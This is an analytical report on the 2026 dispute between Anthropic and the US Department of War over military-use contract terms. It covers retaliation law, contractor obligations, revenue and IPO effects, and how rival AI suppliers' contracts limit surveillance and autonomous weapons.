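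### Punishing speech or reacting to a refusal

Suppose a developer rejects an all-lawful-purposes term in a private email and never mentions it in public, and the department then excludes the developer from defence contracts. The First Amendment protects speech, and a court could easily find that the department was reacting to the refusal itself. Most people would still call this retaliation, since the penalty extends to every other contract the developer might have won. Lin did count Anthropic's private explanations as protected speech, so the developer might argue that officials were punishing the reasons in its email, but it would struggle to prove this without hostile statements from officials.

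Suppose another developer agrees to the term, and its chief executive then attacks the department's surveillance plans in a newspaper. Excluding the company because of the article would almost certainly violate the First Amendment under either court's approach, since the department could not explain the exclusion by pointing to a refused term.

Anthropic both refused the contract term and spoke publicly, and the timing doesn't show which led the government to act against it. Hegseth issued his ultimatum over the contract term on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But officials already knew Amodei's views by then, because he had published his essay in January and given an interview to the *New York Times* on 12 February. Michael's analysis also cites both the stricter terms and the hostility in the press.

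Anthropic's refusal of the term was very probably a necessary cause of the government's measures, since Hegseth had offered to drop the threat if the company signed. Its public criticism probably also made the response harsher. When both causes are present, the result depends largely on which side has to prove what. Lin required the government to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had stayed silent, which it could not do. The D.C. Circuit did not require that proof because it found that Anthropic had not shown a connection between its criticism and the measures.

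If courts follow the D.C. Circuit, a company that refuses a term could have very little protection. Any company in Anthropic's position has refused one, so officials can always cite that refusal as a lawful reason for their actions. A careful official would write a memo that mentions only the term and would stay off social media. Under Lin's approach, a company that refuses publicly has a better claim than one that refuses quietly, which gives companies a reason to publicise disputes that both sides might have settled in private.

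Supporters of the government argue that the department must be able to consider what a supplier says. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who also filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an important supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

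He is right that speech can be evidence of future conduct. If Amodei had announced that Anthropic would cut off any unit that crossed its limits, the department could have excluded the company for that threat without punishing an opinion. But Amodei had said nearly the opposite in his public statement of 26 February. He said that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology in an ad hoc way, and he had offered to help replace Claude. The department could reasonably infer that Anthropic would be a difficult supplier, but it had much less reason to infer that it would interfere with an operation.

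The scope of the penalty is better evidence of motive than the wording of a memo. A department that needs unrestricted models has an obvious reason to keep a restricted one out of its weapons systems, but that need does not explain an order that stops the Treasury from using Claude to summarise documents, or a contractor from using it for unrelated commercial work. Courts also do not give such orders the latitude they give the government as a customer. A company that refuses therefore has fairly strong protection against broad punishment, but much less against being excluded from the work of the department it refused.

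Henderson's reading of the statute would help companies that refuse the government more than a win on free speech would. It would protect a developer that sent one private email as well as one that published an essay, because the department would need evidence of malice in both cases. It would not force the department to buy from either.

### The position after the rulings

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided when the government filed its opposition on 18 November. Under the federal appeal rules, a party normally responds to such a request only if the court asks it to, so the opposition suggests that at least one judge was interested. Still, courts refuse most of these requests, and a majority of the court's active judges would have to vote for a rehearing. Anthropic can point to the tension with the Hesai decision, since keeping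 a court's rulings consistent is one of the main reasons for the full court to rehear a case.

If the court grants the request, it will ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment. But the exclusion would remain in force unless the judges also suspended it or Anthropic eventually won. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

The National Law Review reported no further action in the California case after the permanent injunction. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling removed the reason for pausing the government's April appeal, but that appeal concerned only the preliminary injunction. An appeal of the final judgment would go to the Ninth Circuit, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin's finding on retaliation, two appeals courts would disagree about what motivated the same officials during the same week, and the Supreme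 Court would have more reason to intervene.

Contractors have to follow both rulings in the meantime. The California judgment frees them from Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic and from the Section 3252 designation. Civilian agencies may also use Claude again. The Washington ruling leaves the FASCSA exclusion in place for Department of War contracts.

The surviving exclusion probably restricts contractors more than the Section 3252 designation that Lin blocked. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal note from before the final rulings, the Justice Department told the California court that this designation would not stop a contractor with a general licence from using Claude as a tool to write software for a military system. The standard FASCSA clause would cover that work once it applied.

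It is less certain when the clause applies. Steptoe wrote on 19 October that the department had not yet posted a formal exclusion order in the federal contractor database, which it must do to implement the exclusion broadly. A contractor that checks the database as the clause requires would find nothing about Anthropic. However, the department had already told some contractors directly to remove the company's products. The National Law Review advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement anyway.

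For the engineering firm that writes military software, reviews a bank's contracts and runs its own payroll, the position is roughly as follows:

- If a contracting officer has told it in writing to stop using Claude, it must remove Claude from the military work, including from coding tools and from products by other suppliers that contain the model.
- If it has received no such instruction, it should find out where the military project depends on Claude and prepare a replacement, but it probably does not have to remove anything yet.
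- It may keep using Claude for the bank and for payroll, preferably on separate systems.
- Before signing a certificate, it should check whether the wording covers only the military contract or the whole firm, because a false statement to the government can bring penalties of its own.

The advice about separate systems reflects a dispute over how far the exclusion extends. Steptoe reports that the department has suggested contractors cannot have Anthropic's products on certain systems, even when they are not using the products to perform a defence contract. The firm sees a practical risk that a payroll assistant using Claude could then cause a contractor problems if it ran on the same network as a military project. Steptoe thinks such a restriction may exceed the department's power under FASCSA. A contractor could challenge it, but would be suing a customer whose future contracts may be worth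 far more than access to Claude.

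## What refusal cost and earned in the market

To win a preliminary injunction, Anthropic had to show that the government's measures were causing it harm that a later judgment could not repair. Three of its executives described that harm in sworn declarations in March 2026. They estimated their figures from company records less than two weeks after the break, and they were trying to persuade a judge to act quickly.

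### The losses Anthropic predicted

Reuters listed the main estimates in an article that The Standard carried. They cover progressively larger groups of customers.

| Business at risk | Estimated loss | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected contracts with the Department of War | Over $150 million of annual recurring revenue, immediately | Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector |
| All work for the department, including by contractors | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue | Krishna Rao, chief financial officer |
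| All public-sector customers | Much or all of the more than $500 million of annual recurring revenue expected in 2026 | Ramasamy |
| The whole company | Possibly "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue | Rao |

Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of continuing business at its current rate. Anthropic's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a year) was about $14 billion in February, so the $150 million was about 1.1% of it. Some of the $150 million was business Anthropic expected to win but didn't yet have. The cancelled agreement with the department was worth an average of at most $100 million a year.

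Anthropic had more to lose in later years. Ramasamy said the company's public-sector run rate had quadrupled between December and January, and that it had projected multiple billions from such customers over the next five years.

The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces much of Rao's declaration, in which his largest figure depends on how customers interpreted the government's actions. Hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk if customers thought the measures covered only work for the department, and much more if they thought they could lose government contracts over any dealings with Anthropic. Rao expected defence contractors and other firms that depend on the department to take the broader view, and estimated that revenue from them could fall by 50–100%. He then adjusted the total for how likely each kind of customer was to take that view.

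As an invented example, if Anthropic expected $1 billion in 2026 from firms that depend on the department and $20 billion from everyone else, a 75% spending cut by the first group would lose it $750 million. Losing a tenth of its revenue from everyone else would add $2 billion to that loss, while losing a hundredth would add $200 million. With figures like these, the total depends most on how much revenue Anthropic loses from everyone else, and it would lose several billion dollars only if many customers with no defence work left too.

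Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, gave examples of customers who had already reacted. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which wiped out more than $100 million of expected business. This was probably a direct effect of Trump's order, which covered that agency. Smith's other examples were spillover losses:

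- The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total.
- One customer paused a $15 million contract.
- A financial technology company cut a $10 million contract to $5 million and blamed the situation with the Pentagon.

At a hearing on 10 March, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, said a drug company had also asked to shorten its contract by ten months. *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*, a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, says he also described paused negotiations over a $50 million contract. That may be a different deal from the one Smith described, or someone may have misheard "fifteen" as "fifty", so Smith's sworn figure of $15 million is safer to use.

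Smith's three examples show that spillover was real, but they add up to at most $200 million, far less than several billion dollars. That is 1.4% of the February run rate, and most of it was in negotiations that could still resume. Smith also said that more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion and doubt". They were a tiny fraction of the more than 300,000 business customers Anthropic had at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*, though they may have included some of the largest.

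Anthropic had an obvious reason to stress the harm, but the executives risked prosecution if they lied under oath, and a company that constantly needs new investment has some reason not to exaggerate its weakness. The government did not dispute that defence contractors had begun to reassess their use of Claude. According to PPC Land, Judge Lin found that three deals had been cancelled and that other potential partners had delayed talks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) held in its injunction opinion that Anthropic was suffering irreparable harm. That finding does not confirm any particular sum, and Lin's August decision describes the loss of billions as something Anthropic feared if the measures stood.

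### Why customers with no duty to leave might hesitate

No law required a bank to stop using Claude, and Anthropic told its customers so the day Hegseth posted. But the government did not concede that the post had no legal effect until a hearing on 24 March. Until then, customers had to choose between what the Secretary of War had said and the legal opinion of the company he was attacking. S&P Global reports that Mongan complained the concession came 25 days after the post, which more than 13 million people had read.

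Even a small risk of losing defence work could justify a contractor's decision to stop using Claude. Suppose a firm makes $50 million a year from defence work, and Claude is worth $1 million a year more to it than the next-best model. The firm should switch if it thinks there is more than a 2% chance of losing the defence work by using Claude. Even if its lawyers were 95% sure that the ban was invalid, the remaining 5% risk would be enough to justify switching.

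Rao described several events that made such a risk seem real. A major investor told him that the department had contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. Law firms sent clients alerts suggesting that contractors might be wise to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. Another investor forwarded a market analysis that called the designation a "sanction". That word was likely to alarm banks, which face heavy penalties for dealing with parties under financial sanctions.

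A customer with no government work also had to consider whether Anthropic would remain a good supplier. Rao feared that losing customers would put off investors, and that trouble raising money would then drive away more customers. Anthropic had earned just over $5 billion in revenue since it began selling its models, but it had raised more than $60 billion from investors to pay for computing and research. If investors had stopped funding the company, Claude could have fallen behind its rivals, leaving a hospital that had signed a three-year contract with an inferior model.

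The government could also retaliate further. At the 10 March hearing, Mongan asked it to promise not to do so before the next hearing, and a Justice Department lawyer declined to make any commitment. Customers had reason to worry about this, as the June export restrictions showed.

The customers in Smith's and Mongan's examples mostly reduced their commitments but kept some relationship with Anthropic. A customer loses little by pausing a negotiation or shortening a contract while it waits for the courts to rule. The effect on revenue can take months to appear, because a customer that signs for one year instead of two pays the same amount in the first year.

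### Revenue after the refusal

Anthropic grew very quickly after the break. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, put its revenue run rate at more than $19 billion by 3 March, up from roughly $14 billion a few weeks earlier and $9 billion at the end of 2025. By 7 April it was above $30 billion, according to a company statement carried by LatestLY. The $150 million that Ramasamy expected to lose was 0.5% of that.

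Run rates can exaggerate a good month, so revenue already earned is a better measure. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the nine months to 30 September 2026, compared with $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to the updated filing cited in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). Revenue for the whole of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the newsletter writer thezvi. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* gives $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. The other quarterly figures in the table are approximate and were calculated by subtraction.

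| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | – |
| October–December 2025 | $2.1 billion | 50% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.8 billion | 130% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 140% |
| July–September 2026 | $16.8 billion | 45% |

Customers did not leave in large numbers. Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion of its 2025 revenue from customers who pay by usage. That revenue usually stops when a customer stops using Claude, so a mass departure in March would have been visible by April.

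Rao was not necessarily wrong, because his estimate assumed that the government's measures would remain in force, and the court blocked the broadest of them after 27 days. Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the injunction eased the damage to its reputation and gave its commercial partners more certainty. On 6 April, according to Mondaq (2026), the government told the court that it had restored access to Anthropic's products and directed contractors to reinstate them. The FASCSA exclusion stayed in place for defence work, but the measures most likely to deter customers such as banks and drug companies were suspended for almost all of Anthropic's fastest period of growth.

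Even if the measures had remained, Anthropic's growth would not show that the penalty was harmless. The penalty's cost is the difference between what Anthropic earned and what it would have earned without it, and nobody observed the second figure. If the run rate would have reached $33 billion in April without the dispute, instead of $30 billion, the dispute was costing Anthropic $3 billion a year while its revenue was more than tripling.

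Extending the trend from before the break is one way to estimate the missing figure. Almost all the growth from $14 billion to $19 billion came before 27 February. If that growth took three weeks, the run rate was rising by about 11% a week and at that pace would have reached $31.6 billion by 7 April, slightly more than Anthropic reported. But Bloomberg's sources said only "a few weeks". Two weeks would give $40.8 billion, and four would give $27.8 billion. The published figures are therefore consistent with anything from a loss of more than $10 billion in run rate to a gain of about $2 billion. Growth might also have changed pace for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

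Anthropic's revenue had already grown twelvefold in 2025, before the dispute became public. In its account of the lawsuit, Bloomberg describes surging sales, several viral products and a large funding round early in 2026, and calls Anthropic a market leader in computer programming through its coding assistant, Claude Code. A software company that found Claude Code saved its engineers hours each week would have bought more of it regardless of its views on the Pentagon.

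Thezvi attributes the slower growth in the third quarter mainly to Anthropic's models, which he thinks had become less attractive relative to OpenAI's. He mentions that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, that customers were unhappy with Fable's data-retention terms, and that some people blame the season. Anxiety left over from the June export restrictions may also have contributed, but the figures don't distinguish its effect from those of the other causes. The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion only five days before the quarter ended, so any effect would appear later.

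### Government revenue and the prospectus

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that contracts with government agencies provide less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit. If that refers to 2025, the amount was under $46 million. Ramasamy's figure of $150 million is much higher, but the two are compatible because his included expected contracts, and public-sector business had grown rapidly in January.

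Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because the contract's value, *v* in the refusal game, was small compared with its private business. The same $150 million would have been half the revenue of a developer that took in $300 million. Anthropic's experience is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a small company that sells mainly to the military.

The 1% figure also leaves out indirect sales, such as those through Palantir. Anthropic depended much more on cloud providers. Business Standard reports that Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon and Google. Both companies sell to the military and supply Anthropic with computing power. If they had obeyed Hegseth's post literally, Anthropic could have lost almost half its sales and much of the hardware it needs to serve its other customers.

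*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes the draft prospectus on the president's order and the designation: "The company may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public version, released on 26 October, also warns of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the lawsuits end. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them, or demand extra protection in their contracts, much as the financial and drug companies did in March.

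These warnings are weak evidence of actual losses. Companies list many risks because investors can sue over the ones they leave out, and NDTV Profit notes that SpaceX included a similar warning about its relations with the government. The word "may" is more informative, because a company that already knew of material losses would take a legal risk by telling investors they were only possible. Anthropic's use of the word eight months after the break suggests that it had not identified losses from the dispute that were large relative to its business.

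Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera, reports a stronger claim from Anthropic, that its exclusion has already cost it billions of dollars in missed business. The March declarations said only that losses could reach that level, and no court has set an amount. Both statements could be true if most of that amount is future government contracts that Anthropic now expects never to win.

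### The share listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market debut. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Anthropic was due to receive about $79.4 billion of this.

Reports of Anthropic's value range from $1.27 trillion to $2 trillion because they use different share prices (offer, opening or closing) and different share counts. Some count only existing shares, while others use the fully diluted count, which adds shares that employees and others may receive later, for example through stock options. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives both values at the closing price, about $1.3 trillion and $1.8 trillion. Dividing the reported values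 by the share price gives roughly 13 billion existing shares and 18 billion fully diluted shares, and these two counts reproduce all the published figures.

| Moment | Share price | Value, existing shares | Value, fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Opening trade | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| First day's close | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.75 trillion |

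Adevărul gives the company's diluted value at the offer price ($1.5 trillion) alongside its undiluted value at the close (about $1.27 trillion). A reader could conclude that the company lost value on a day when its shares rose 17%.

The listing is good evidence that the funding crisis Rao feared did not happen. By 30 June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total, according to the filing that thezvi quotes, up from the more than $60 billion Rao gave in March. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) adds that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies put $26 billion into a private placement. Google and Microsoft sell to the Department of War, so they were openly making the kind of investment Hegseth's post had tried to forbid.

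Share price is a much weaker measure of the cost of refusing. Anthropic had no public share price in February, when Trump and Hegseth announced their measures. Estimates of its value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November, but The Paypers links these changes to a company briefing on its finances and a drop in technology shares. Investors might also value a company highly after it had lost billions to the dispute if its remaining business was growing fast enough.

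Public shareholders will have little power to make Anthropic accept the government's terms. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Amodei said after the listing that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure", but he was talking about how fast it trains and releases models, not about its limits on military use.

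### What refusing may have earned

Refusing a government can also attract customers. The number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year with Anthropic had doubled by April, according to the company statement in LatestLY. Some may have admired the refusal, or seen it as a sign that Anthropic would keep its promises to them too. But Anthropic attributed its growth to demand for Claude, and many of these customers had probably started testing it before 27 February, since large companies usually test a model for weeks before spending that much.

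Consumers can switch more easily. A person who dislikes OpenAI's agreement with the department can cancel ChatGPT and install Claude in five minutes. But downloads and cancellations in the week after a political dispute are a poor measure of what a refusal earned, because downloads are free and many people who try an app soon stop using it. The number of new subscribers still paying several months later, compared with the trend before the dispute, would be much better evidence.

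At $20 a month, the standard price of a Claude subscription, 625,000 extra subscribers would bring in $150 million a year, enough to replace the direct loss, while replacing $2 billion would take more than 8 million. Consumer goodwill could plausibly have made up for the lost military contracts. But subscriptions provided only $789 million of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, about 17%, so goodwill could explain only a small part of the company's growth in 2026.

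OpenAI, which signed an agreement with the department, also grew. The Paypers cites a source who told Reuters in October that OpenAI had reported annualised revenue of $50 billion to investors and expected $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI was seeking investment at the time, so it had reason to present its growth favourably. OpenAI said that growth had accelerated after it launched its GPT-6 Astra model. Any customers it lost by signing were too few to stop its growth, but it may still have lost revenue, just as Anthropic may have lost revenue by refusing despite its own growth. Both companies' results seem to depend mostly on the quality of their models.

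Employees may have mattered more to Anthropic's decision than customers did. Twelve days before the break, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) cited a source who said some of the company's engineers were uneasy about working with the Pentagon at all. Fortune (2026) suggested that if Amodei gave in, he could lose the trust of talented people who had joined because Anthropic promised to build AI responsibly. By September the company had about 5,300 employees and $35 billion in revenue over the previous year, or $6.6 million per employee, so $150 million equals the average revenue from about 23 people. That revenue doesn't disappear when an employee leaves, but losing a few leading researchers could delay a model worth far more than the contract.

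Staff at rival companies also supported the limits. On 26 February, more than 100 Google workers wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for similar restrictions on military use of its Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026). In March, dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that current AI cannot "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". The court also cited a warning from 38 people in the field, very probably in the same brief, that the measures against Anthropic would discourage professional debate about AI's risks.

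These letters show that a company which accepts may upset some of its own researchers, but not how much that harms the company. Signing a letter is much easier than giving up a well-paid job, and a researcher who wants limits on military use may still prefer to argue for them from inside Google. Resignations and the share of job offers that candidates accept would be better measures, but both would need to be compared with the months before the dispute, because AI companies constantly recruit from one another.

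### How to isolate the effect

Anthropic and the cloud providers that sell Claude could use their billing records to separate the cost of the penalty from Anthropic's general growth. The most useful comparison would be between defence contractors and similarly sized firms in the same industries that do no defence work. Both groups gained access to the same new models and coding tools, but only the contractors had defence revenue at risk.

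Suppose defence contractors and firms without defence work each spent $100 million a year on Claude before 27 February. Six months later, the contractors spend $200 million a year and the other firms spend $250 million. The contractors' spending has doubled, so Anthropic's total revenue shows no sign of a problem. But if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the contractors are spending $50 million a year, or a fifth, less than they would have without the dispute.

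That assumption may be wrong, because security rules may make defence firms slower to adopt all software. A researcher should first check whether the two groups' spending grew at the same rate in 2025, and then look at their spending on rival models. If contractors cut back on Claude while buying more from OpenAI and Google, the dispute is the likely cause. If they fell behind on every supplier's models, something else probably held them back.

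Timing could show which measure reduced contractors' use of Claude. Contractors faced Hegseth's ban and both designations until the March injunction, but only the FASCSA exclusion after it. If they resumed their unrelated commercial use of Claude in April, the ban probably caused the earlier drop. If they did not, they may have feared the department regardless of their legal obligations.

This comparison would miss any spillover or goodwill that affected both groups equally. If a bank and a missile manufacturer each cut their spending by 10% because they doubted Anthropic's future, the difference between them would be zero. To find those effects, a researcher could compare American firms without defence work with similar foreign firms that have no dealings with the US government. The foreign firms would have less to fear from Washington, although they too might worry about a supplier that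 could lose its funding. The data would have to end before 12 June, when the export restrictions gave foreign customers a new reason to worry about relying on Claude.

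## Whether rivals supply what one company refuses

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that he had many other vendors. By the day before, xAI had already agreed to let the department use its Grok models on classified systems, according to press coverage that the US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites in a letter to Hegseth. OpenAI followed on 27 February, Google in late April and five more companies by 1 May. These deals gave the department other suppliers, but those suppliers can substitute for Anthropic only if they allow the uses it refused.

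### What the other suppliers signed

On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are security ratings for cloud systems that handle classified data (level 7 is stricter). DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* notes that it was unclear which companies already had permission to run their products on these networks. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that OpenAI and SpaceX had supplied tools for military work before the announcement.

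Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's, which allow use for any lawful purpose. Only OpenAI has published substantial parts of its contract.

| Supplier | Agreements in 2026 | All-lawful-purposes term | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | By 23 February; 1 May | Yes, according to Fortune | None |
| OpenAI | 27 February, amended by 2 March; 1 May | Yes, followed by limits | Main clauses of the February and March versions |
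| Google | 27 April; in the 1 May announcement | Yes, followed by a statement on two uses | Phrases quoted in the press |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | 1 May | Yes, according to Fortune | None |
| Oracle, Reflection | 1 May | "Lawful operational use", according to the department | None |

Warren complained in July that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether any had received wording that the department had not offered Anthropic in February. The answer to the second question would be the best documentary evidence of whether the department treated Anthropic differently from its rivals.

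Only some of the eight companies offer a substitute for Claude. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure suppliers, and Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote. The main substitutes are OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so the department can run and retrain the model on its own machines. The developer could still attach conditions to the licence, but it could not enforce them by cutting off access.

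Google's deal seems to have been looser than OpenAI's. The Next Web reports that it gives the department access to the Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", and that more than 580 employees had signed a letter urging the company to refuse such a deal. The contract reportedly states that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the full details are classified and cites a source who says Google has no veto. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, as calling the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

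His criticism seems fair. Contracts usually impose duties with "shall" or "must", so "should not" leaves room to argue that Google has only expressed a preference. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, the department could monitor a whole city and still comply with the contract by putting an officer in charge.

But Google also turned down some military work. Tom's Hardware reports that in February Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. So a company that accepts an all-lawful-purposes term can still decline particular projects. Leaving a contest is much less likely to bring a penalty than refusing a contract term, but it gives the company no say over how the department uses the models it already has.

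### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could replace Anthropic without having the same problem over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, if those issues were why the government had dropped Anthropic. OpenAI could do so mostly because of differences in wording.

OpenAI published its main clauses on 28 February. They begin by letting the department use the system for all lawful purposes, and then set these limits:

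- The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.
- It may not take over other high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval under the same authorities.
- It may not carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and intelligence work must comply with a list of existing laws and directives.
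- It may not support domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other law.

OpenAI summarises its limits as no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It told Amnesty International in June that all three are in the agreement, but the published clauses contain them only with qualifications. If department policy let a weapon operate without human control in some situation, the weapons clause would allow it too, although the summary would rule it out. The unpublished parts of the contract may be stricter.

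The first version also left a gap on surveillance. Suppose the analyst had phone location data from a broker and asked OpenAI's model who had attended last Saturday's protest. The department could have argued that openly sold data was not "private information", and that a list covering one afternoon was not "unconstrained" monitoring.

An amendment that OpenAI announced on 2 March mostly closed this gap. It bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data, so the analyst's request would now breach the contract. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

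The amendment covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not apply if an analyst studying a foreign crowd happens to collect data on American tourists. Warren asked whether the eight companies' contracts allow such incidental surveillance. The amendment also opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as allowing any legal tracking. That reading is hard to reconcile with the ban on tracking through purchased data, since the government can often buy such data legally.

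OpenAI's July principles apply to its existing work for the department and to new partnerships. OpenAI says the three contractual restrictions are consistent with the principles, but the principles are looser on weapons. They rule out systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization", but humans don't have to decide on every action and may instead decide in advance which type of target a system can attack, where and for how long. On surveillance, the principles rule out "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic monitoring, which may allow monitoring that a government has authorised. They also name abuses that the published clauses do not, such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights.

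In the post introducing its July principles, OpenAI said its contract included a flat ban on directing autonomous weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes that ban to the principles themselves, which do not contain it.

| Use | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's published clauses | OpenAI's July principles | Google's reported wording |
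|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data | No unauthorised or unconstrained monitoring | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance; the oversight condition may apply |
| Autonomous weapons | No weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | Allowed if humans set suitable limits in advance | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight |
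| High-stakes decisions | Not among the two limits it kept | None that existing rules reserve for a human | None without appropriate human judgment | None reported |

The companies differ on Michael's example of an interceptor that destroys a Chinese missile without waiting for a human. Anthropic's limit would forbid Claude to run it. OpenAI's contract would allow it if department policy did, and the July principles would allow it if commanders had restricted its targets, area and operating time. On paper, OpenAI had therefore accepted most of what Michael wanted on weapons. On surveillance, it obtained a limit that is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because it covers tracking a few people as well as mass surveillance.

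### Limits that depend on existing law

OpenAI's weapons clause forbids only what some other rule already forbids, but it is still useful because OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke its own directive. Outsiders might never find out about the breach or might have no right to sue.

The existing rules on autonomous weapons are permissive. Warren, citing the Congressional Research Service, writes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department wrote the directive, decides what level is appropriate and can amend it.

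OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so its protections would survive a later change. In examining this claim, Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, point to the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". "Applicable law" would ordinarily mean the law in force when the department uses the system. The contract gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, only in a sentence about testing. The sentence that restricts autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. OpenAI could argue that the two sentences should be read together, but it can't be confident of winning. Even if it won, it would have preserved a directive that allows some autonomous weapons.

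Surveillance law is also unsettled. Platformer describes an October 2025 lawsuit in which three labour unions accused the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security of using AI to monitor people for their political views. A supplier to those agencies whose only limit was tied to existing law might not know whether they had broken that limit until the courts decided, which could take years.

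A free-standing ban avoids this delay because it applies even when the law allows the use. It also makes the question more factual, since compliance depends on whether a person took part in the decision to fire rather than whether a policy required it. But words such as "mass" and "fully autonomous" still need interpreting. In practice the department would interpret either kind of limit first, often in secret, and the supplier could object only if it learned what had happened. The department disliked free-standing bans partly because its own lawyers already decide what the law permits, while a supplier's ban gives another party a claim to interpret the rules of an operation.

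### What technical safeguards add

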